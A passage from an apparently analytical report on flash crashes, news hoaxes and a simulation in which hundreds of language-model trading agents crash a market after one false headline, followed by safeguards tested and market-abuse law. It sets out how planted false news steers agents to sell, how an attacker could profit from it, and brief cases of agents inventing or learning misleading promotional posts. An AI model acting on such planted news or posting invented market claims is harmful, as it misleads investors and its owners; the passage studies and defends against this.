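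Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many market makers had programs that stopped automatically after a large price move, so that people could check for bad data or unknown news. A significant number of these firms then left the market altogether. Accenture, a large consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent price came from a placeholder offer, which market makers post far from the real price because a rule requires them to always quote a price. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices.

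Each automatic stop protected the firm that used it, but so many firms stopped trading at once that sellers were left without buyers. Safety controls on AI agents could have the same effect if they shut down many buyers at the same time.

### How volume fed the selling

In the 2010 flash crash, trading programs read each other's outputs, which were trades rather than text. Waddell & Reed's program used trading volume to decide how fast to sell. Its sales pushed the price down, high-frequency traders' programs responded to the price, and their trades added to the volume that Waddell & Reed's program was using. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), published the same day as the staff report, described this as positive feedback.

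The effect can be written in the same form as the loop between posts and prices. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells leads to k further trades among fast traders. If V is the total volume in a minute:

V(this minute) = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × V(last minute)

The feedback strength g is therefore 0.09 × (1 + k), and volume settles at B / (1 − g). With a hypothetical B of 20,000, the program sells about 2,000 contracts a minute if nobody passes them on (k = 0). If each contract changes hands five more times (k = 5), the program sells about 3,900 a minute, even though no additional investor wants to buy. Once k is above about 10, g is above 1, and selling keeps accelerating until the program runs out of contracts or something interrupts it.

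Volume is usually a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb. This time it included the same contracts several times over, and the program had no way to detect the repetition. A reader of posts can similarly count one sales report several times.

The 15-second burst came at the very end of the selling before the pause, so it can't have sped up much of that selling. The earlier trading matters more, because high-frequency traders handled nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, and the staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose.

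### Programs that behaved as usual

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade by more than 15,000 accounts to check whether the fast programs had malfunctioned. They identified 16 high-frequency accounts from trading on the three days before the crash. They then compared how these accounts' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, before and during the crash.

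The pattern didn't change significantly while the price was falling. On all four days, the high-frequency traders together held no more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers no more than 1,500. During the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. That was at least five times what the two groups usually held combined, so the price had to fall until somebody else was willing to buy.

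An earlier version, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. This is compatible with the later finding, because quickly selling whatever one has just bought does harm only when buyers are scarce. A developer who tested one of these programs on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong. Testing a trading agent alone, or on historical prices that its orders can't move, would miss the same kind of problem.

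### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can trade against them. CFTC (2015) alleged that his spoofing contributed to the crash.

Sarao modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. As the price moved, the program kept adjusting the orders to stay at least three or four price steps above the best offer, where other traders could see them but almost nobody could trade with them. Like false commentary, the orders were meant to mislead anyone whose decisions depended on the order book. They created an impression of heavy selling, and Sarao traded on the price movements that followed.

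According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao later admitted that the program ran for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes in total on the day of the crash. He also admitted that its orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all offers to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, and the court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of more jail time because of what the government called "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

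Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he was spoofing, but not whether the crash would have happened anyway, and there are good reasons to think it would have. The CFTC's complaint alleged that he used the program on more than 400 trading days, and only one of them had a crash like this. The program's orders also disappeared at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall, and removing offers to sell shouldn't push a price down. If the orders contributed, they must have done so by driving buyers away earlier.

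Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this with records of both waiting orders and completed trades in the E-mini market. They confirmed that sell orders far from the market price had piled up in the hour before the crash. But on the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the order book had little or no relationship with later prices. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the large sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it. They conceded that nobody could now rule out that some programs had watched those distant orders and withdrawn because of them.

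The large sale isn't a complete explanation either. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. It kept selling until about 2:51, so it sold most of the remaining 40,000 or so while the price was rising. Roughly the same amount of selling accompanied both the fall and the recovery, and the main difference was how many traders were willing to buy. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to nuclear power plants, where many parts interact in complicated ways and trouble in one quickly reaches the others. That seems to describe the crash better than any explanation based on a single cause.

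### Did five seconds end it?

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel E-mini orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, which gathers orders and finds a single price for them. The price reversed direction almost immediately, and the regulators' staff credited the pause with giving buyers time to return.

Aldrich and colleagues raise another possibility, that traders withdrew because their data made no sense and came back once they knew which prices were old. Reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, began arriving later and later at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label these reports as late, and the recovery followed. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the staff didn't consider data delays the main cause. The pause and the new labels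 came so close together that one event isn't enough to separate their effects. The pause may also have allowed the data to catch up.

Regulators have since relied heavily on trading pauses, so the uncertainty about whether the 2010 pause worked matters. If it did work, it did so in a market with plenty of potential buyers who needed a moment to assess the situation. A pause would help less if everyone who checked again was still reading the same false report.

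### When the trigger was text

In August 2000 a fake press release announced that the chief executive of Emulex, a US maker of computer-networking equipment, had resigned and that the company would restate its profits. Mark Jakob, who wrote the release, had worked for the newswire that distributed it and was losing money on a short sale of Emulex shares. Financial news services repeated the story. The shares fell by about 60%, and Wang and Saxena put the loss at $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The exchange halted trading, the company denied the story, and the shares regained most of the loss the same day. Anyone who had sold near the bottom still lost money, because the correction didn't undo their trades.

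On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The hoax needed no intermediary because it came from a trusted source's own account. The companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, as Wang and Saxena recount. That was about 1% of their total value. The agency and the White House quickly denied the report, and prices recovered within minutes. The speed suggests that programs did some of the selling, but we can't tell how much from prices alone.

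On 22 May 2023, Twitter accounts spread a picture, probably AI-generated, of black smoke beside what looked like the Pentagon. Some of the accounts had paid for verification badges, and one posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, while the local fire department and the Pentagon said there had been no explosion. This was the only one of the four hoaxes to involve AI, and it had the smallest effect. People near the Pentagon could check the claim by looking at the building, and no major US news agency had confirmed it.

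The false headline of 7 April 2025 had a far larger effect, without any forgery. Share prices had been plunging since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs the week before. That morning a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and he was noncommittal. Shortly after 10 a.m., posts on X (formerly Twitter) claimed Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. A popular account that reposts market headlines repeated the claim, CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters ran it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% earlier that morning, was briefly up more than 3%. The White House called the report fake news, and the index dropped back within minutes.

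A reader who checked several outlets that morning would have found matching reports that all came from one misreading. Agents that compare sources before trading could mistake such reports for independent confirmation unless they also trace where each source got the story. The claim was also plausible. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries other than China, and the S&P 500 rose by more than 9%. Traders who bought on the false headline were right about how much a pause would be worth, even though Hassett had not said what the headline claimed.

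The size of the four moves depended more on how much the claim would have mattered if true, how credible the source looked and how nervous the market already was than on how elaborate the fake was, which had little effect. Four cases can't establish this firmly, particularly because they are famous for having moved prices, so the list leaves out false headlines that everybody ignored.

### What carries over to AI agents

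In these events, as in a market of AI trading agents, many traders acted on the same input, they acted faster than anyone could verify it, and too few others were ready to take the opposite side. Language models also seem to respond to some of the same signs of credibility as people. In Wang and Saxena's tests, certain false reports changed the agent's decision every time. When the researchers kept the claim but removed a named source or a sign of urgency such as the word "BREAKING", those reports never changed the decision. Such an agent might have ignored an anonymous rumour about the White House but sold on the Associated Press version, as many traders did. Wang and Saxena also replayed real hoaxes, including the Emulex release, to newer models in the crash simulation described in the next section.

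The volume loop of 2010 is a weaker parallel because language models are too slow to pass thousands of contracts around in seconds. Faster programs could do so with whatever the agents sell, however. Agents could also cause a sudden fall if many of them sold on the same headline at about the same time.

To match Waddell & Reed's $4.1 billion sale, each of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts would have to sell about $27,000 worth of the same asset within 20 minutes. A sale that large and well coordinated looks unlikely, but a few hundred accounts might be enough to have a similar effect on a small company's shares.

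Agents also have an advantage over the trading programs of 2010 because they can read a denial and reverse their trades. Waddell & Reed's program would have kept selling whatever anyone published. If thousands of agents read the same denial, prices could recover as quickly as they fell, provided the agents check the news again soon and find the denial more credible than the hoax. Better fact-checking would prevent only some crashes, however, since the 2010 crash involved no false claim.

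### How to judge a claim that AI agents did it

Wang and Saxena cite a public warning from the Bank of England in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and a letter from Democrats in Congress asking the SEC about herding by agents. Both concern what agents might do and attribute no particular price move to them, so they are not evidence that agents have already caused a crash.

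The investigation of the 2010 flash crash shows how hard it is to attribute a crash to particular traders. Officials took five years to charge Sarao, even though they had trading records that identified individual accounts. Researchers then disputed whether his orders had contributed to the crash, partly because, as Aldrich and colleagues explain, outsiders couldn't inspect or rerun the trading programs involved.

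If a news report from 2025 or 2026 blames AI agents for a sudden price move, the timing alone is therefore weak evidence. Agents, people and older programs may all respond to the same headline, and any programs that share a setting could place identical orders. Broker records showing that agent accounts placed a large share of the orders would be much stronger evidence, though the agents might still have been reacting to a fall that someone else started.

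The best evidence would come from the agents' logs. If owners or brokers keep the prompts, and the same version of the model is still available, investigators can rerun the model without one headline or post and see whether it still sells. Nobody could do this with the traders in the 2010 flash crash. After rerunning the model, investigators could match the affected orders to the order book to see how much of the price move those orders could explain.

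## A simulated crash caused by language-model traders

Researchers can change one rule in a simulated market and run it again, which they can't do with a real event like the 2010 flash crash. For *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena measured how three language models react to bad news, then had hundreds of simulated agents trade on those reactions. They chose which safeguards to test based on what published trading agents lack.

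### What 15 published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena selected 15 academic designs, including StockAgent, from 127 candidate papers. Two reviewers scored each design on nine measures, such as how it limits losses and whether it checks its news, and agreed on 126 of the 135 scores. No paper described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. No design both recorded a news item's source and required a second one before trading on it.

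The designs also have a lot in common. Fourteen of the 15 read news, and 12 used OpenAI's GPT-4 family. TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

Software may have safeguards that its paper doesn't mention, so Wang and Saxena also audited the seven designs with public code. None of the seven had code outside the model that enforced a limit on losses or holdings. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-control agent and a stop-loss, which sells a holding automatically once the price falls to a set level, but its code contains neither. But none of the seven programs could place a real order, and a company that connected one to a broker might add its own limits, so the audit can't show how many agents trading real money lack these controls.

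### How three models reacted to bad news

Each test gave a model a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. The price had moved by between −6% and +6% in the previous five minutes. Half the tests also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model could buy, sell or hold. Each of the three models gave 324 answers.

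Wang and Saxena also replayed four real hoaxes: the Emulex press release, the Associated Press tweet, the Pentagon explosion, and a 2022 tweet in which an account impersonating the drugmaker Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. The table shows how often each model sold.

| News | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
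| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

The models nearly always sold the whole holding after the SEC report. Luna usually held after the reports of explosions, and in most of those answers it wrote that the news needed confirmation. But it sold after the SEC report, which had no source, so it didn't consistently wait for confirmation.

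The tweet in the table said "the President" where the original had named Barack Obama. With the name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of answers, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently memorized the event, since changing one name made it sell again. Tests that replay famous hoaxes word for word can therefore overstate a model's ability to spot false news.

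The models also differed when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. If its holding was already losing money, DeepSeek sold after a 6% fall in 89% of cases. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its holding was losing money.

Many real agents could look for confirmation of a report, but the models had no way to do so. Selling before confirming a report can also be sensible for one owner, because if the report is true, anyone who waits will sell at a lower price. It becomes dangerous when many agents do it within a few minutes.

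### The price, second by second

The simulated market trades one share with a fundamental value of $100 for an hour. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. For every dollar of mispricing, they trade 80 shares a second. If other traders sell s shares a second, the price p changes each second by:

λ × [80 × (100 − p) − s] + a little random noise

The price stops falling at s / 80 dollars below fundamental value, where the value traders buy as fast as the others sell.

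Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, roughly the time TradingAgents needs. The agents' turns are staggered within that interval. At each turn, an agent buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured in the decision tests. The SEC report reaches 14 in 15 agents, matching the share of published designs that read news. In a group of 400 agents, if every agent that receives the report sells its 300 shares, the total sold is about 112,000 shares.

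Wang and Saxena compared this headline with two large sales by an outside program. They used the smaller sale to test whether agents can turn an ordinary price fall into a crash, and the larger one to imitate the 2010 flash crash.

| Seller | Shares | Time | Shares per second | s / 80 | Simulated fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller program | 120,000 | 600 seconds | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Larger program | 220,000 | 300 seconds | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
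| 400 DeepSeek agents after the headline | 112,000 | 240 seconds | 467 | $5.83 | 9.6% |

The formula predicts both programs' effects almost exactly, but the agents' sales push the price much lower than it predicts. The formula gives the average gap while selling continues, whereas the simulation result is the lowest price. For the programs, these two measures nearly match because the programs sell steadily. Each agent sells all 300 shares in one order, and several orders sometimes arrive almost together by chance, which pushes the price well below its average.

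In a calm market, one such order lowers the price by 12 cents. When the price is volatile, the simulation raises price impact up to fivefold to imitate the way waiting offers disappeared in 2010, so the same order can lower the price by 60 cents. Each cluster of sales then pushes the price further down before the value traders can respond. The average gap doesn't change, because the value traders' purchases also move the price more.

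If the orders arrive at random, the price typically swings about 60 cents around its average when price impact is low, and about $1.40 when it is highest. A fall of two or three of the larger swings from the average would leave the price $8.60 to $10 below fundamental value, which fits the simulated low of 9.6%. The agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings on average, much closer to the formula's average discount of $5.83 than to the discount at the lowest price.

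### How many agents it took

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash and ran each setting 50 times. A group of 100 DeepSeek agents almost never crashed the market after the headline (2% of runs), but 150 agents did so in 30% of runs and 200 agents in 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. Two hundred agents hold only 60,000 shares, half as many as the smaller program sold without causing a crash, but they sell them much faster.

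In a typical run with 400 agents, nothing happened for four minutes while the models decided. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, but by then the agents had sold 63% of their owners' shares at prices at least 5% below fundamental value. An attacker who had shorted the stock before posting the headline could have profited without hacking any of the agents.

The agents could also cause a crash without false news. The smaller program's sales became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and 94% with 300, because these agents sold once they were losing money. It took far more Gemini agents to have this effect, and Luna agents made no difference. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the 2010-sized fall deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

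The result for the larger program is fairly reliable, but the result for the smaller program is less so. Each probability in the simulation comes from only nine answers by a model. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, the larger fall stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most cases. The share of runs in which the agents turned the smaller program's sales into a crash varied from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents and from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents.

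The experiment also has no comparison group of people or simple programs given the same headline. Any group of traders that sold everything within four minutes would crash this market, so the experiment can't show that language models are more dangerous than other traders. *Project Logos*, from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, aims to compare language-model agents with rule-based ones and to study how they amplify stress.

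### Freezes, limits and second sources

Three of the controls Wang and Saxena tested were safeguards missing from the published designs:

- The freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A fixed rule triggers it, so nobody waits for the model.
- The hard loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The agent keeps its shares and can't hold more than 300.
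- Source corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

They also tested the trading pause rule that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The rule keeps the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, and stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

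| Control | False headline | Smaller program | Larger program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze, loss limit and corroboration | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

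Corroboration works only against false news, because the agents react to prices during the programs' sales. It also has to work for nearly every agent. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. A second outlet might repeat the first, as happened with the false tariff headline of April 2025. Checking only that an item comes from a known source would probably have let all four replayed hoaxes through.

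The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price and lowered the limit. The pause started about twice per run during the larger program's sales, but 400 DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall. An exchange sees only the price, while a broker can also see how much each agent holds and has lost.

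Agents sometimes trigger the freeze when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, 400 DeepSeek agents triggered it 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. Combined with the loss limit, it still removed nearly all of the agents' effect on crashes.

Wang and Saxena also tested whether a freeze would trap owners when the bad news was true, by lowering the fundamental value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their owners did 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse than if they had held their shares. With the freeze and loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

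This test favours the freeze, though, because the value traders immediately know the new fundamental value and trade on it. The agents know nothing that the value traders don't, so stopping them can't make the price less accurate. In Ross and colleagues' market, agents received a good estimate of fundamental value and improved prices, so freezing them could have made prices less accurate. A real freeze would probably stop both kinds of agent.

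### Why selling at a loss made it worse

The hard loss limit stops an agent from trading but does not sell its shares, whereas an ordinary stop-loss does. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

The first agents to lose 3% sell automatically, which lowers the price and pushes other agents past their own limits, so those agents sell too. These sales need no decision from a language model, so they don't spread out over 240 seconds. If all 400 agents sell their 120,000 shares before the value traders can respond, the price falls by:

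120,000 × $0.0004 = $48

This uses the price impact of a calm market, but price impact rises with volatility. The freeze didn't help either, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. All 150 runs with the larger program still collapsed.

The size of the collapse depends on unrealistic assumptions. Every agent has the same 3% trigger, and the value traders never buy more than 80 shares a second per dollar of mispricing, however cheap the share becomes. In a real market, new bargain hunters would probably step in before a sound company lost half its value. But the direction of the result is consistent with Kohli's simulation, in which giving clients different settings for their risk rules roughly halved market-wide selling.

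*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) gives some further support. In its simulated market, reducing leverage (trading with borrowed money) prevented many more crashes than reducing one-sided buying or selling pressure. Leverage can force traders to sell after a loss, much as a stop-loss does.

### Changing the assumptions

Wang and Saxena changed one part of the experiment at a time. The table shows some of the results, all from DeepSeek agents except for one row that mixes all three models.

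| Change | Headline crashes, 200 agents | Headline crashes, 400 agents | Larger program's fall, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Price impact doesn't rise with volatility | 0% | 100% | 13.4% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
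| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Agents decide every 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |

Mixing models barely reduced the headline crashes because all three models sell on the headline. It helped more with the larger selling program, since Luna doesn't sell on price alone. Agents given long-term or value-investor personalities held their shares after the headline, but agents told to follow price trends sold as prices fell. With these personalities, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller program's sales into a crash in every run, while the same number without personalities had no effect.

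The results for split orders and constant price impact support the explanation of why the price fell so far. With 200 agents, the average selling rate alone would lower the price by only about $2.90, so a crash needs large orders that arrive together in a volatile market. With 400 agents, the average selling rate is enough to cause a crash on its own.

Varying the agents' cycle lengths made the biggest difference. When each agent had its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. Varied cycles are probably more realistic than the same 240-second cycle for every agent, so the main result may exaggerate the risk from a few hundred agents. But real agents can also act at the same time, since many may start work when the market opens or respond to the same news alert. Faster agents did more damage during the larger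 program's sales because they started selling sooner as the price fell.

The simulated share was also thinly traded. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the depth. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, caused a crash every time. However, each simulated agent held $30,000 of the same share, probably more than most customers would let an agent put into one company. If agents held an average of $3,000 each, it would take about ten times as many to cause a crash.

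Another objection is that the agents took their decisions from a table of earlier answers instead of from a live model. In 15 runs, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each agent's decisions live for ten minutes after the headline, using prices that the agents' own sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and all 5 runs with 400, the same as with the table.

### If the agents could read posts

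The agents in this market react to prices and to the same outside headline, and they write nothing for each other to read. The crash that follows the headline therefore begins as a correlated error. Selling by some agents can lower the price and lead others to sell, but no agent can copy or correct another's opinion.

A forum could make corroboration less reliable. If an early seller repeated the SEC report in a post, other agents might treat the post as the second source they needed. Fayaz and colleagues saw something similar in their live test with simulated accounts. One agent mistook an article looking back at a March attack in Kuwait for news of a new one. Another repeated the mistake 2 minutes and 20 seconds later. A third used the false claim in its reasoning before a fourth checked the story and posted a correction 7.5 minutes after the original post.

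In the simulated market, most agents would have sold by then. Even a quick correction might not have been enough, since the agent that made the mistake received one the next day and kept describing a new attack in its notes.

Posts might not speed up a crash, though. Fayaz and colleagues found that agents that saw a fresh post borrowed its wording more often, but found no detectable effect on trades that morning. Trading rules took one to four trading days to spread. Over the week, agents that could communicate were more likely than isolated agents using the same model to sell the same share within half an hour of one another.

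The slow spread of rules could matter most for stop-losses. All ten Opus agents in one group moved their automatic selling prices for TSMC to between $438 and $442, and eight chose exactly $440. If enough agents did this in a real market, posts could create the shared trigger that Wang and Saxena had to assume. Posts could also prevent it, because agents in the same group spread out some of their selling prices so that they wouldn't all sell at once.

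## What market-abuse and competition law forbids

Selling a share short and then posting a false headline about it is illegal in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The attacker in Wang and Saxena's simulated crash could have done this. The owners of the 400 agents that sold on the headline probably would not have broken the law, although the agents' sales caused the crash. Market-abuse law covers deception and artificial prices, and competition law covers coordination between rivals. Both apply to people and companies, so when an agent does something forbidden, a court has to decide who is liable.

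### What the texts prohibit

Section 9 of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) lists specific kinds of manipulation. Section 10(b) is broader and works through SEC rules, mainly Rule 10b-5. For futures and other commodity contracts, the Commodity Exchange Act bans spoofing, and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 copies much of Rule 10b-5. In the EU, Article 15 of the Market Abuse Regulation bans manipulation and attempts at it, and Article 12 defines manipulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated text).

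| Rule | What it forbids | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of trades that moves a price or creates active trading | The purpose of getting others to trade |
| Exchange Act, section 9(a)(4) | False or misleading statements about important facts by someone trading the security | The same purpose, plus knowledge or reasonable ground to believe that the statement is false |
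| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Deceptive schemes and false statements connected with a securities trade | Intent to deceive, or in most courts recklessness |
| Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Bids and offers that the trader means to cancel | Intent to cancel before anyone trades |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Similar fraud involving commodities, futures and swaps | Intent or recklessness |
| EU Article 12(1)(a) | Trades, orders or other behaviour that give false signals or hold a price at an artificial level | None stated |
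| EU Article 12(1)(c) | Spreading false or misleading information, including rumours | The person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |
| EU Article 12(2)(d) | Publishing an opinion on an asset one has a position in, without disclosing the position, and profiting from the effect on the price | None stated |

Under section 9(a)(2), even genuine trades can be illegal. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against two men whose brokerage had propped up a share price with real purchases. The court held that manipulation can be illegal "solely because of the actor's purpose", according to the opinion published by FindLaw. Waddell & Reed's sale in 2010 moved prices much further, but the company sold to protect itself against losses, so the sale doesn't meet this test.

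The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that carelessness isn't enough for a private claim under section 10(b). Lower courts generally accept recklessness, which means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. Prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation to get criminal penalties. According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli, a convicted individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

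The EU definition depends more on effect. A trader whose orders give a false signal can escape Article 12(1)(a) only by proving a legitimate reason and showing that the conduct fits a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. Regulators have accepted very few, so an honest trader would normally argue that the signal wasn't false. Article 12 also explicitly covers orders, including algorithmic ones, that disrupt a trading system, make genuine orders harder to identify or create a misleading signal, particularly by starting or worsening a trend. Sarao's program would fit this description even if nobody could prove that he meant to cancel the orders.

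The UK applies its own version of the European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), including Articles 12 and 15. The main difference is in criminal law. An EU directive requires most member states to make serious, intentional manipulation a crime. The UK never joined that directive and relies on its Financial Services Act 2012, which covers misleading statements made knowingly or recklessly and false impressions created on purpose. A separate EU regulation has contained a similar ban on manipulation since the end of 2024 for cryptocurrencies, which mostly fall outside the Market Abuse Regulation.

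### Intent and effect in three cases

Suppose a customer buys shares in a small company and tells an agent to post that a takeover is coming, which the customer knows is untrue. The intent is plainly the customer's, and the post is illegal under all these systems. If the customer says only "promote this share" and the model invents the takeover, US law is less certain, because a customer who never read the post may not have known what it said. A prosecutor could argue that the customer was reckless to let a language model advertise a share unchecked, since these models are known to make things up.

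In the US, it is usually legal for a trading agent to promote shares its customer owns if everything it posts is true, although anyone a company pays to promote its shares must disclose the payment. In the EU, the same promotion can still be manipulation if the customer hides the holding and profits from the higher price. StockAgent's agents, which post tips about shares they own, would have to disclose those holdings.

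If an owner asks only for profit and the agent learns that misleading posts are profitable, as the posting program in Byrd's simulation may have done, the owner may lack the purpose or guilty state of mind that US law requires. An owner who finds an invented trade in the agent's posts and leaves the agent running meets that requirement. An owner who never checks the posts is harder to convict, which gives owners some reason not to check.

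The EU's "ought to have known" test reduces this advantage, because a court can ask what a careful owner would have noticed. Article 12(2)(d) might be easier still to apply, since the program held the asset, published opinions about it and disclosed nothing. However, the article refers to "taking advantage" of access to the media, which a court could read as requiring some awareness. A regulator might also rely on Article 12(1)(a), which covers "any other behaviour" and has no knowledge test. But if Article 12(1)(a) covered every false post, the knowledge test in Article 12(1)(c) would serve no purpose.

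In the remaining case, thousands of agents honestly repeat one false claim and trade on it. Whoever invented the claim may be liable. The owners of the other agents did not intend to deceive anyone, so they are not liable under US law unless they were reckless. In the EU, their liability depends on how easily they could have found out that the claim was false. An owner whose agent repeated the false tariff headline of April 2025 could point out that CNBC and Reuters had carried it. An owner whose agent repeated an unsourced post about an SEC investigation would have a weaker defence.

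The agents' sales are even harder to treat as manipulation than their posts. Each order is a real offer to sell, so it gives no false signal. Together the orders may push the price to an artificial level, but Article 12 applies to what each person does, or to people acting in collaboration. One agent's sale of 300 shares barely moves the price. Market-abuse law therefore does little to restrict the sales that caused the damage in the simulated crash.

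Section 9(i) of the Exchange Act lets the SEC make rules restricting a trading practice during extraordinary volatility, regardless of the traders' intent. The SEC must first find that the practice has contributed significantly to such volatility before and is reasonably certain to do so again. A simulation can't show that a practice has already contributed to volatility in a real market, so the SEC would probably have to wait for at least one serious episode before using this power against trading agents.

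### User, developer, broker or platform

The user is the most likely defendant, but the case against them weakens as the agent becomes more independent. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of independence, from agents that only give advice to agents that run a portfolio while people set only the goals and constraints. A user who approves every trade has chosen each one, but at the highest level the user may not know about a trade until afterwards. If the user is a company, Article 12(4) extends liability, in accordance with national law, to the individuals who took part in its decision.

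The US Department of Justice has already tried to hold a developer responsible for a customer's manipulation. It charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for Sarao, with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less connection to any particular trade than Thakkar had. A firm that sold an agent with built-in instructions to talk up its owner's shares would have a closer connection, because it would have chosen the deception itself.

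Rule 10b-5 also distinguishes between people who make a false statement and people who help. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the maker is whoever has ultimate authority over the statement. For an agent's post, that is presumably the account's owner, not the company that trained the model. But in 2019 the Court held that someone who knowingly passes another person's lie on to investors can also be liable.

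A broker that unknowingly carries out a manipulative order is unlikely to be liable. Section 9(f) lets investors sue anyone who "willfully participates" in manipulation, which requires more than processing an order. Brokers do, however, also have surveillance duties. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects social media platforms from most civil claims over what users post, but not from federal prosecutions. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 covers text written by a platform's own AI.

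### Why tacit collusion is usually legal

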